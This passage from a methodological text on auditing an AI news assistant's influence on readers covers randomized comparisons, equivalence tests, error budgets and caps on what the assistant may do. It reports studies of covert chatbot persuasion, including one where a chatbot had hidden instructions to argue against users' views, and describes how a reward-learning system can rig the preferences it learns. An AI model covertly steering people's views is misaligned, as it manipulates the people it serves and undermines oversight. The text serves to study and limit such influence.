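Other probes impose losses, such as the runs of failures that can expose confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues proposed that test but consider even sixteen failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, since people would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. They call for consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify, and for stopping once the information gained no longer justifies the burden. The example with x₂ uses a simple version of that stopping rule. A fourth question would reduce the margin of error by 0.045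 but might shift the reader by another 0.05, so the auditor should stop at three.

Asking for consent can spoil a measurement, because a reader who knows that a particular story is a test may react to it differently. A reasonable compromise is to ask readers before week one whether they accept a stated number of harmless, truthful tests at unannounced times, and to show them afterwards which items were tests.

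### A licence to influence

So far the auditor has chosen the probes. An assistant also has good reasons to probe, because it has to learn what its users want. But permission to probe could become permission to influence, since almost any attempt to influence a user can be described as an attempt to learn something.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how a system that learns its goal while pursuing it can end up choosing that goal. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the larger reward asks the mother, and so picks the answer while appearing to learn it.

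Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can change the result it should expect. A news assistant could have this problem. If it asks readers what grabbed them today, they will favour sensational stories, but if it asks what was worth their time, they will favour serious ones. If developers reward the assistant for engagement and let it choose the question, it will tend to ask the first. An auditor can test whether the choice of question matters by assigning the questions to readers at random. If the two groups' average answers imply different preferences, whoever chooses the question influences the result.

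Passing this test is not enough. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program's goal is a win for white or a win for black, and the program plays the matching side. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is not riggable, but the program gains by swapping because it then has to lose, which is easier than winning. An assistant could likewise leave the average estimate of its readers' preferences unchanged while getting many individual readers wrong in ways that suit it. A stronger property, which Armstrong and colleagues call "uninfluenceable", requires the result to depend only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. This is very hard to guarantee when those facts are a person's preferences and the learner talks to that person every day.

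Choi and colleagues' planner suggests another reason for caution, since its inputs differed most from the standard controller's when it was most uncertain about the state. If an assistant may probe until it is confident, it will be allowed to probe most with the readers it understands least, and a developer whose assistant estimates preferences badly will be allowed more influence. It would be safer to fix the number and type of probes in advance, have the auditor choose them and assign them at random where possible, and log each one. Any shift the probes cause counts towards the limit, so an assistant that asks a reader three questions, each of which may shift x₂ by 0.05, would have 0.35 of its 0.5 left for everything else.

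## Comparing users with people not exposed to the system

Even a perfect measurement of a reader's preferences in week twelve doesn't show what that reader would have preferred by then without the assistant. No survey, log or probe can record this, because the reader did use the assistant.

Random assignment solves this problem for averages. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups start out alike except for chance, and a crime wave affects both. The group without the assistant then shows where its users would have been on average. Let Y(1) be a person's state in week twelve with the assistant and Y(0) their state without it. The auditor sees only one of the two for each person, but

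average of Y(1) − average of Y(0) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

so the difference between the groups estimates the average influence, though nobody's own influence is visible.

Comparing users with their own past is a poor substitute for comparing them with people not exposed to the system. In a trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, students became less lonely over the semester with or without a well-being app, though those with the app improved faster.

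### What the comparison group does instead

The choice of baseline is partly a value judgement, and it also determines what a trial can show. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas after either chatting with a language model or reading a fixed AI-written reply. The chats temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. Both groups were exposed to AI output, so the difference between them shows the effect of conversation, not the effect of AI as a whole. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares personalised with non-personalised models over five days of advice-seeking by 992 people, so it isolates the effect of personalisation. Both designs suit a limit defined relative to a reference system, but not one whose baseline is life without AI.

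The comparison group must also be free of indirect influence. Suppose the assistant shifts its users by 0.55, and their conversations with friends in the comparison group shift that group by 0.10. The measured difference is then 0.45, so the assistant would wrongly pass if the limit were 0.5. Assigning whole towns or workplaces to one group or the other would reduce this spillover but leave the auditor with far fewer independent units to compare.

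### Feeds switched on, switched off and reordered

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Other experiments in the same series, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on either.

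In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out a reversal of the 0.12 shift.

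The likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off. But only about a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from the rest in ways nobody measured. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the Meta experiments showed that removing an algorithm doesn't undo its influence, rather than that it had none. An auditor who takes an assistant away from existing users and sees no change could likewise wrongly conclude that the assistant hadn't influenced them.

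The index combines preferences, such as which policy areas people put first, with judgements that depend partly on beliefs, such as whether the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were acceptable. Taken alone, policy priorities shifted by 0.11. Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not shift, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days to show them either more or fewer posts expressing partisan animosity. Users who saw more of these posts felt about two degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw fewer felt about two degrees warmer.

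*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test, which used a browser extension to apply one of five alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. Across 9,386 people, the new rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. An effect that small is within the margin of error of the null result on X, so the two findings don't conflict. The researchers found no effect on well-being. Behaviour changed slightly, with time spent falling on Facebook and Reddit and rising on X.

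That experiment has two limitations that matter for an audit. First, the extension changed only what each participant saw on a desktop computer, not what they saw on their phone, what their friends saw or what people posted. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Second, many participants dropped out. 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The groups lost people at similar rates, which makes comparing them more credible, but those who stayed may react differently from those who left.

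### Persuasive chatbots and what remained of their effect

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models. Most of the conversations were meant to persuade people of a position on a political issue, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model raised agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

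*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people who talked with a persuasive AI to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the persuasive AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3).

The outcome in both studies was a policy attitude, which is closer to a preference than to a belief. But the first study found that conversations packed with factual claims persuaded people most, so changed beliefs may account for a good part of the shift. (The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.)

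In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a strategy's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes, but in one of the experiments it was the least effective way to change what they did. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, which also covered donations to charity, AI initially raised 15 pence more than professional canvassers out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the difference on a new donation was 1 penny, with a margin of error of about 4 pence. This rules out a lasting advantage of 15 pence, but not one of a few pence.

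Researchers paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose their own topics, which makes their trial more like an audit of the news assistant. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. Then they gave a random group a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening.

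After eight weeks, the hidden instructions had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07). In another randomly assigned group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the trial shifted them by 0.36. About 81% of people in each group answered the final survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result. The trial can rule out an average shift of 0.1 or more on this issue, which is a fifth of the news assistant's limit.

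The effect was small partly because 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Assignment to that chatbot raised the share who heard its side of the argument by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those it reached was about 0.07 (0.034/0.51), assuming the instructions changed attitudes only by exposing people to that argument. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so how long the effect lasted and whether it grew are unknown.

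Their analysis also keeps opposite shifts from cancelling out. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other, so they counted any movement towards the chatbot's side as positive. On an ordinary scale of support, the shifts of 0.022 among supporters and 0.057 among opponents would have averaged less than 0.01. An auditor can do the same only if they know which way the assistant pushes each reader.

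### Weeks of ordinary use

The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier for its findings on liking and wanting, measured several kinds of outcome at once. Compared with colder versions of the model, friendlier ones had these effects on 100-point scales:

| Outcome | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Preference | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | Belief | +4.9 |
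| Feeling positive just after a conversation | Mood | +2.5 |

A month after a single conversation, by contrast, the researchers detected no effect on the first two outcomes. The four weeks of friendlier conversation also had no effect on emotional health, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that friendly and cold models don't differ, on average, by any practical amount in their effect on emotional health. Because both groups talked to AI, the comparison can't show whether talking to AI itself affects emotional health.

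Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of AI use itself in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, with the one-day group as the comparison. Asking both groups to give up AI makes it less likely that people will drop out of only one group or guess which results the researchers hope for. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others in person more often. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state.

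Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still 0.16 lower than in the comparison group. This later figure is less reliable because 76% of the fourteen-day group answered the follow-up, but only 66% of the one-day group did. If lonelier people in the fourteen-day group, or less lonely people in the one-day group, were especially likely to skip the follow-up, part of the difference would come from who answered.

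Some null results are only weak evidence that a system has no effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games. It lasted 21 days, included 183 people and found no overall effect on loneliness, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With about 90 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations before any adjustment for initial loneliness, so the trial would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found.

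### What an average leaves unknown

All these results are averages, which can hide opposite shifts, as with the users at +1 and −1 described earlier. A trial can still put limits on how many people a system changed. Suppose 50% of people hold some view without the assistant and 55% hold it with the assistant, in samples so large that chance plays no part. There are four types of people:

| Type | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Share |
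|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Holds the view | Holds the view | a |
| Moved towards | Doesn't | Holds the view | b |
| Moved away | Holds the view | Doesn't | c |
| Never | Doesn't | Doesn't | d |

The trial gives two equations:

a + c = 0.50

a + b = 0.55

Subtracting the first from the second gives b = c + 0.05. The share of people whose view the assistant changed is therefore

b + c = 0.05 + 2c

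The share who moved away, c, can be as low as zero but can't exceed 0.45, because everyone who moved away is among the 45% who don't hold the view with the assistant. So the assistant changed the views of between 5% and 95% of people. At the upper extreme, 50% moved toward the view and 45% moved away from it.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives such bounds for any change to a product or programme. Let p₀ be the share of people with the better outcome without the change, and p₁ the share with it under the change. The fraction harmed is the share who would have the better outcome only without the change. It is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. In the example, this gives 0 to 45%, the range for c. Movement in either direction counts towards a limit on influence, so the range for the share changed is twice as wide.

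More participants would not narrow the range, because it is an identified set, meaning it contains every value consistent with unlimited data from the trial. Kallus proves that the fraction harmed has a single possible value only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same characteristics gives the same answer under one of the two conditions.

The experiment on X shows that an average effect near zero can be consistent with many people changing their answers. Among people who kept the algorithm, 23.4% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 22.4% of those who had switched it off. Ignoring sampling error, the switch could have changed the answers of anywhere from 1% to 46% of people. Part of the upper figure may be inconsistency, since someone who answers at random could give different answers with and without the algorithm even if it had no influence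 on them.

Kallus extends the bounds to outcomes measured on a scale, and the result is more worrying for a limit on each reader's shift. Suppose the liking for sensational stories follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, in both groups. The assistant could still have lowered that liking by more than 0.5 in as many as 80% of readers, if it raised it by much more in the rest.

### Narrowing the range

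Information from before the trial helps because the auditor can calculate the bounds within groups of similar people and then average them. In the table, half of the readers held the view at the start, and each assistant raises the overall share who hold it from 50% to 55%.

| | Held the view at the start | Didn't hold it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 90% → 95% | 10% → 15% | 50% → 55% |
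| Share it changed | 5–15% | 5–25% | 5–20% |
| Assistant D | 90% → 80% | 10% → 30% | 50% → 55% |
| Share it changed | 10–30% | 20–40% | 15–35% |

One early question cut the upper bound from 95% to 20% for C and 35% for D. It also shows that D moved at least 5% of all readers away from the view, which the overall figures don't show. An early measurement helps less when answers are on a scale. If the earlier and later measurements have a correlation of 0.7, the 80% in the bell-curve example falls to 73%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it falls only to 57%.

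Assuming that the assistant moves people in only one direction narrows the range much further. If nobody moved away, c is zero and the share changed is exactly 5%. Under the same assumption, the average shift also limits how many people can have shifted a lot. With an average shift of 0.034, as in the covert chatbot trial, at most 7% of people can have moved by 0.5 or more towards the chatbot's side, because 7% moving by 0.5 would produce that average even if nobody else moved. At the top of the 95% interval, the limit is 14%.

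But the assumption needs justification. It is plausible when a system argues one side to everybody, though some people react against pressure. It is much less plausible for an assistant that personalises its stories and may strengthen whatever leaning each reader has. Data can refute the assumption, as with assistant D, but can't confirm it. Assistant C's results are fully consistent with it, but they are also consistent with C having moved 7.5% of readers away from the view.

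### Switching the assistant on and off for one person

A reader can also serve as their own comparison. The auditor switches the assistant on in some weeks and off in others, ideally in random order, and compares the reader's answers. If each weekly answer has an error of 0.3, six weeks on and six weeks off give a margin of error of 0.34 on the difference, which is small enough to be useful for checking a limit of 0.5. Unlike a comparison between groups, this method measures the effect on one identifiable person.

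The design works only if the assistant's influence disappears in the off weeks, so that those weeks show the baseline. Influence that persists into the off weeks is called carry-over. Suppose the assistant adds 0.1 to a reader's preference in every week that it is on. The auditor alternates one week on and one week off, starting with an on week, and measures the preference at the end of each week. The table shows the average difference between on and off weeks, and how far the assistant would shift the same reader's preference in twelve weeks of normal use.

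| Part of a shift that remains a week later | On weeks minus off weeks | Shift after twelve weeks of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Nine tenths | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| All | 0 | 1.20 |

The design detects less of a change the longer the change lasts. A permanent change raises measurements in the off weeks as much as in the on weeks, so the comparison misses it entirely.

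Pausing between the periods helps if the influence fades quickly. But if nine tenths of a shift remains after each week, it takes 22 weeks to fall to a tenth of its original size, and no pause is long enough if the change is permanent. The auditor could instead compare how much the answers rise during on weeks and off weeks. In the last row, they rise by 0.1 in each on week and don't rise in the off weeks. But with an error of 0.3 per answer, the margin on that difference for one reader is 0.66.

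Some carry-over seems likely in practice. The users of X kept the accounts they had followed. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of this remained three weeks later. The lower loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial also outlasted the break from AI, but people in the fourteen-day group reported still using AI less, so their continued lower use may have contributed as well as the break itself.

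Auditors of influence often want to measure carry-over, which is a nuisance in most trials. To do so, they can compare readers whose assistant is turned off after twelve weeks of use with readers who have never had it. Any difference is influence that remains after the assistant is turned off, though again only on average. People who have never used the assistant become hard to find once it is popular, so the best time to create a comparison group is at launch, by giving a random half of those who sign up access immediately and the other half access only after the audit's last measurement.

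## Deciding whether the limit has been kept

Suppose an auditor runs a trial like this when the news assistant launches, with 20 readers who have the assistant and 20 who are still waiting for it. After twelve weeks, liking for sensational stories is 0.3 higher among the users, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.92. The interval extends to nearly twice the limit of 0.5, so the trial doesn't show that the limit has been kept. The interval also includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and the developer may announce on that basis that the assistant doesn't change its readers.

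Researchers often make this mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76–85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, while only 4–8% explicitly said that the study might have missed a real effect. In an audit, the mistake also makes an assistant that influences its readers more likely to pass if the trial is small. If an assistant shifted its readers by 0.6, a trial with 20 readers in each group would show "no significant change" about half the time.

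A statistically significant change is not necessarily a breach. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) compares two invented trials of a reading app, where a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not be worth the cost. The gain is 0.30 in the trial with 100 pupils per group and 0.03 in the trial with 10,000 per group. The two gains are equally significant (p = 0.034), but the second is clearly too small to matter.

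### Three possible verdicts

The auditor should compare the interval with the limit instead of with zero. The assistant has kept the limit if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and has broken it if the whole interval lies above 0.5 or below −0.5. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive.

| Interval for the shift | Significant change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.32 to 0.92 | No | Cannot tell |
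| 0.05 to 0.35 | Yes | Kept |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Yes | Cannot tell |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | Yes | Broken |

Statisticians call a test for the verdict "kept" an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data would be surprising if the true shift were 0.5 or more, and the other whether they would be surprising if it were −0.5 or less. The assistant passes if the data would be surprising in both cases. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies inside the limits. The risk of a false pass is still only 5%, because the true shift can't be beyond both limits at once. If the limit applies in one direction only, one of the tests is enough, and it is called a non-inferiority test.

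Drug regulators use a stricter standard. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls for a 95% interval, which lowers the risk of a false pass to 2.5%. The calculations below use a 5% risk.

Failing an equivalence test does not prove a breach. *REACT to NHST* (2023) points out that the usual test has only two outcomes, so it does not distinguish an effect that is too large from inconclusive data. Inconclusive data are common. When *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to replications of studies that had reported no effect, 11 remained inconclusive.

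Someone has to fix the limit before seeing the data, because anyone who could choose it afterwards could choose the verdict. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether the value people place on five safeguards, such as a right to appeal, depends on how often the hiring system makes mistakes. Four of the five intervals lay within the preregistered limit of 0.05. The fifth estimate, for human involvement, was −0.046, but its interval ran from −0.067 to −0.025, so the result was inconclusive. With a limit of 0.03, two of the four passes would also have become inconclusive, one of them because its interval extended 0.0004 past the limit.

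Repeating the audit has a similar effect. If an assistant's true shift is exactly at the limit, each audit has a 5% chance of passing it, and the chance of at least one pass in ten independent audits is 40%. Shifts that each pass an audit can also add up to a breach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which tests AI systems that grade text, warns that its bounds on single effects don't limit how far those effects can slowly accumulate over repeated rounds. If an auditor compares each of four successive versions of the news assistant with the one before and approves them all, each version could add 0.4, for a total shift of 1.6. The auditor should therefore compare every version with the same baseline.

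### When a poor trial helps the developer

Careless measurement makes the two groups in a drug trial look more alike, which usually hurts a company trying to show that its drug works but helps one trying to show, in an equivalence trial, that two treatments have similar effects. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity" and warns that a trial without it may be impossible to interpret.

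Suppose the assistant shifts its users by 0.6, but 30% of the people assigned to it never open it. The average shift in the group is then 0.42. Missing answers can also make the shift look smaller. If 40% of answers are missing and a statistician fills the gaps by drawing from the same pool for both groups, a shift of 0.6 appears as 0.36. The agency says that the main analysis of an equivalence trial should not use such methods.

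An auditor can check the survey's sensitivity by adding a third group that receives something known to shift people. If the survey doesn't detect that shift, a pass for the assistant means little. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the survey clearly detected the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, so an insensitive survey doesn't explain the near-zero result for the covert chatbot. Shifting people on purpose requires their consent and a harmless topic.

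### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the distance between the true shift and the limit. Suppose that the limit on the average shift is 0.2 standard deviations, that the true shift is 0.1, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of a correct pass. The number per group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 1,240

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error and 0.842 to the 80% chance. This assumes that the questionnaire measures preferences without noise. If half the variance of the answers is noise, the total variance is twice as large and the trial needs about 2,470 people per group.

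If the limit is 0.2 and the true shift is 0.15, even a noise-free trial needs about 4,950 people per group. If the true shift is 0.2, no number is enough. For the news assistant, with a limit of 0.5 and a true shift of 0.1, 78 per group would be enough. Lakens gives 429 per group for a limit of 0.2, assuming a true shift of zero. With groups of that size, an auditor would pass an assistant with a true shift of 0.1 only 43% of the time.

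Checking a limit on several preferences requires larger groups, because the assistant has to pass the test for every preference. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing two tests and a 1% chance of passing twenty. Raising the chance to 99% per test, which takes about 3,150 people per group, gives it an 82% chance of passing all twenty.

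All these figures are for averages. An average shift of 0.1 could mean that everyone moved by 0.1, or that one person in ten moved by a full unit and nobody else moved. In the second case, a tenth of users are far beyond a per-person limit of 0.2, or even 0.5, yet the assistant would still pass the trial of 1,240 per group 80% of the time. If the people who moved were a random tenth, the standard deviation of answers would rise only from 1 to 1.04, which is within the trial's margin of error, so the spread would hardly help to detect the problem. Adding more people would not make the trial a test of a per-person limit, as the earlier bounds on individual effects imply.

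### When the assumptions allow a range

Sometimes even unlimited data would give only a range, called the identified set. Suppose the auditor assumes that answers understate the change in a preference and clicks overstate it. Answers have risen by 0.10 and clicks by 0.41, each with a standard error of 0.05. The estimated range for the true change is then 0.10 to 0.41, and both ends are uncertain.

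Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that covers the whole range with 95% probability from one that covers the true value with that probability. The second is shorter. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, so an error at the other end doesn't matter. The auditor can then extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96:

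| Interval covers | Lower end | Upper end | Verdict, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole range | 0.002 | 0.508 | Cannot tell |
| The true value | 0.018 | 0.492 | Kept |

The limit applies to the true value, so the second interval is the right one. Adding more readers would narrow it towards 0.10–0.41 but no further.

The shortcut fails when the range is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. If the range shrinks to a point, adding 1.645 standard errors gives only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the number of standard errors, C, to satisfy

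Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the width of the range and s is the larger of the two standard errors. In the example above, w/s is 6.2 and C is 1.645. A width of 0.02 would give a C of 1.80, and a width of zero gives the usual 1.96.

*Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls this interval a standard tool. However, Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that its most general version relies on an unstated assumption that the data determine w unusually precisely, and offered alternatives. Sampling error can also make the estimated lower end exceed the upper one, and some methods then return an empty interval. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) presents a method that never does.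 But if the ends cross by much more than sampling error could explain, the auditor should doubt the assumption about answers and clicks.

### An error budget for the news assistant

Statistical intervals cover only sampling error, so the auditor also has to allow for the other ways the estimate could be wrong. Suppose the limit on the average shift in x₂, the weight readers put on being informed, is 0.5. The auditor infers x₂ from choices between stories, with 1,000 readers in each group, and finds a shift of 0.20 (ignoring its sign). The allowances below are invented.

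| Source of error | Allowance | Upper end so far | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the estimate) | | 0.20 | |
| Sampling | +0.10 | 0.30 | More readers |
| Reactivity | +0.05 | 0.35 | Readers who answer no early questions |
| Choice model | × 1.2 | 0.42 | An outside measurement of the scale |
| Directions not covered | +0.10 | 0.52 | A new channel, or limits on the assistant |

The sampling allowance assumes that half the variance of the measure is noise. Only the difference in reactivity between the groups counts. An error in the choice model scales the estimated shift rather than adding a fixed amount to it. If choices respond a sixth less to preferences than the model assumes, the true shift is 1.2 times the estimate.

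The last allowance is for what the auditor's tasks leave out. People show that they care about being informed in many ways, and the tasks may cover only some of them. If they cover 80% by weight, the other 20% might include whether readers check a doubtful claim. Suppose this uncovered part could have moved by 0.5 more than the covered part. The overall shift could then be larger than the covered part's shift by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. More data from the same tasks can't reduce this figure, because the uncovered part is an unobservable direction. The 0.5 is a judgement about how far the stories could push readers.

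If only sampling error is counted, the upper end is 0.30 and the assistant passes easily. With the full error budget, the upper end is 0.52 and the result is inconclusive. Four thousand readers per group would halve the sampling allowance and lower the upper end to 0.46, so the assistant would pass. But if the tasks covered only half of x₂, the last allowance would be 0.25, and the upper end would be 0.55 even with unlimited readers.

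Adding the allowances is safer than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which treats them as independent random errors. The last three are possible biases and could all point the same way. The square-root method would give an upper end of 0.37 and a pass with only 1,000 readers per group. The European Medicines Agency warns that it is often impossible to quantify such biases with enough certainty, which is a reason to publish the allowances and let others substitute their own.

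### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor works out how large the factor would have to be to reverse the verdict, rather than defending the value of 1.2. The idea goes back at least to Cornfield and colleagues, who asked in 1959 how strongly a hidden variable would have to be linked to smoking to explain away the association between smoking and lung cancer. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) defines the "breakdown point" of a conclusion as the largest relaxation of an assumption at which the conclusion still holds.

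In the trial with 4,000 readers per group, let k be the factor for the choice model and h the extra movement in the uncovered part. The assistant passes if

0.30k + 0.2h < 0.5

With h at 0.5, the result remains a pass until k reaches 1.33. With k at 1.2, it remains a pass until h reaches 0.7. Both values could be wrong at once, so the auditor should report the whole line that separates a pass from an inconclusive result. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) calls this line a breakdown frontier. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) takes the same approach to two assumptions that economists often make in before-and-after comparisons.

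A breakdown point is useful only if we have some idea of how wrong the assumption is likely to be. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the model's estimate for the most influential recommender was too low by a factor of 2.4, even though the choice model was correct. A pass with a breakdown point of 1.33 should therefore not rely on a model fitted to logs. It is more convincing if a questionnaire with a known scale has confirmed the size of the shift.

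The verdict can also depend on how the data are analysed. Patra and Jha describe studies in which independent teams analysed the same data and reached substantially different estimates and conclusions. Differences in the teams' expertise didn't explain this variation. An auditor can run every reasonable version of the analysis and report how many give each verdict.

### When the data cannot tell

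If sampling error is the main problem, the auditor can recruit more people. Otherwise, the best remedy is usually to add a new measurement channel. In the example with 1,000 readers per group, a task that tests whether readers check doubtful claims might raise the covered share of x₂ from 80% to 95%. The last allowance would fall from 0.10 to 0.025, and the upper end from 0.52 to about 0.45, if the estimate stayed the same.

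Another option is to loosen the limit or restate it, for instance as a limit on responses in named contexts. This is legitimate if the original limit required more than anyone can measure, but not if the aim is to let a particular audit pass. The European Medicines Agency says that when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant difference, researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin they can achieve. The auditor can report that the shift is probably below 0.52, but should not call that a pass. Whoever set the old limit should set any new one, which should apply only to later data.

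The last resort is to restrict what the assistant may do, so that even the worst case stays within the limit. In an earlier example, the assistant filled ten slots each morning, and each slot could move x₂ by up to 0.01 a week. If the baseline is a random selection of the day's stories, slots that the assistant fills at random cause no shift from the baseline, so the auditor only has to cap the number of slots for which the assistant chooses the story itself.

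| Slots the assistant chooses | Worst case after twelve weeks, a tenth fades each week | Worst case, nothing fades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

With seven slots, the unrounded figure is just over 0.50. An auditor can allow six slots if they know how fast shifts fade, but only four if they don't. If shifts don't fade, no fixed number of slots is safe indefinitely. The guarantee also depends on the 0.01, which has to come from experiments that measure x₂ directly or from a cautious guess.

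A different restriction needs no such figure. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI tools that support decisions, describes a cap on how far the probabilities of a system's actions may depart from a baseline, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. By the data processing inequality, a cap on the divergence of a model's outputs also caps the divergence of the actions that follow from them. The same reasoning applies to readers. If the total divergence over twelve weeks is at most 0.02, the probability that a reader ends up with any given preference, measured or not, differs from the baseline by at most ten percentage points.

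This guarantee is very general, but it leaves the assistant almost no room to personalise. Spread evenly over 840 stories, a budget of 0.02 would let the assistant raise the chance of a crime story from 50% to only about 50.3%. Capping the number of slots restricts the assistant less, but readers still lose useful recommendations, and the cap blocks welcome influence along with the unwelcome kind. Kanwal and Tran make a related complaint about a very cautious criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts an AI's policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every one of the person's possible standards. They expect that applying this criterion would lead to inaction in many real cases.

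They also argue that requirements should scale with a system's influence, which seems a sensible way to decide where restrictions are justified. Tight restrictions make sense for political news or products for children, where a hidden shift could do lasting damage, but much less sense for recipes. If an audit result of "cannot tell" counts as a pass, developers gain from weak audits, but if it counts as a breach, small developers who can't afford a large trial will fail however well their systems behave. A temporary restriction that ends once better evidence arrives is a reasonable compromise, because it gives developers a reason to help auditors gather that evidence.

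### What the auditor should report

An outsider can't judge the verdict without knowing how the auditor reached it. Publishing the plan in advance helps: Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology articles reported positive results for their first hypothesis, against 44% of articles that journals had accepted before the results were known. The report itself should include:

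- the exact limit and baseline, who set them and when, and any later changes to the plan;
- the number of people assigned to each group, how many used the assistant and how many answered at the end, with the treatment of missing answers;
- the estimate and its full interval for every preference covered, including those with inconclusive results;
- evidence that the measurements could have detected a shift as large as the limit;
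- the error budget, with the reason for each allowance and the rule for combining them;
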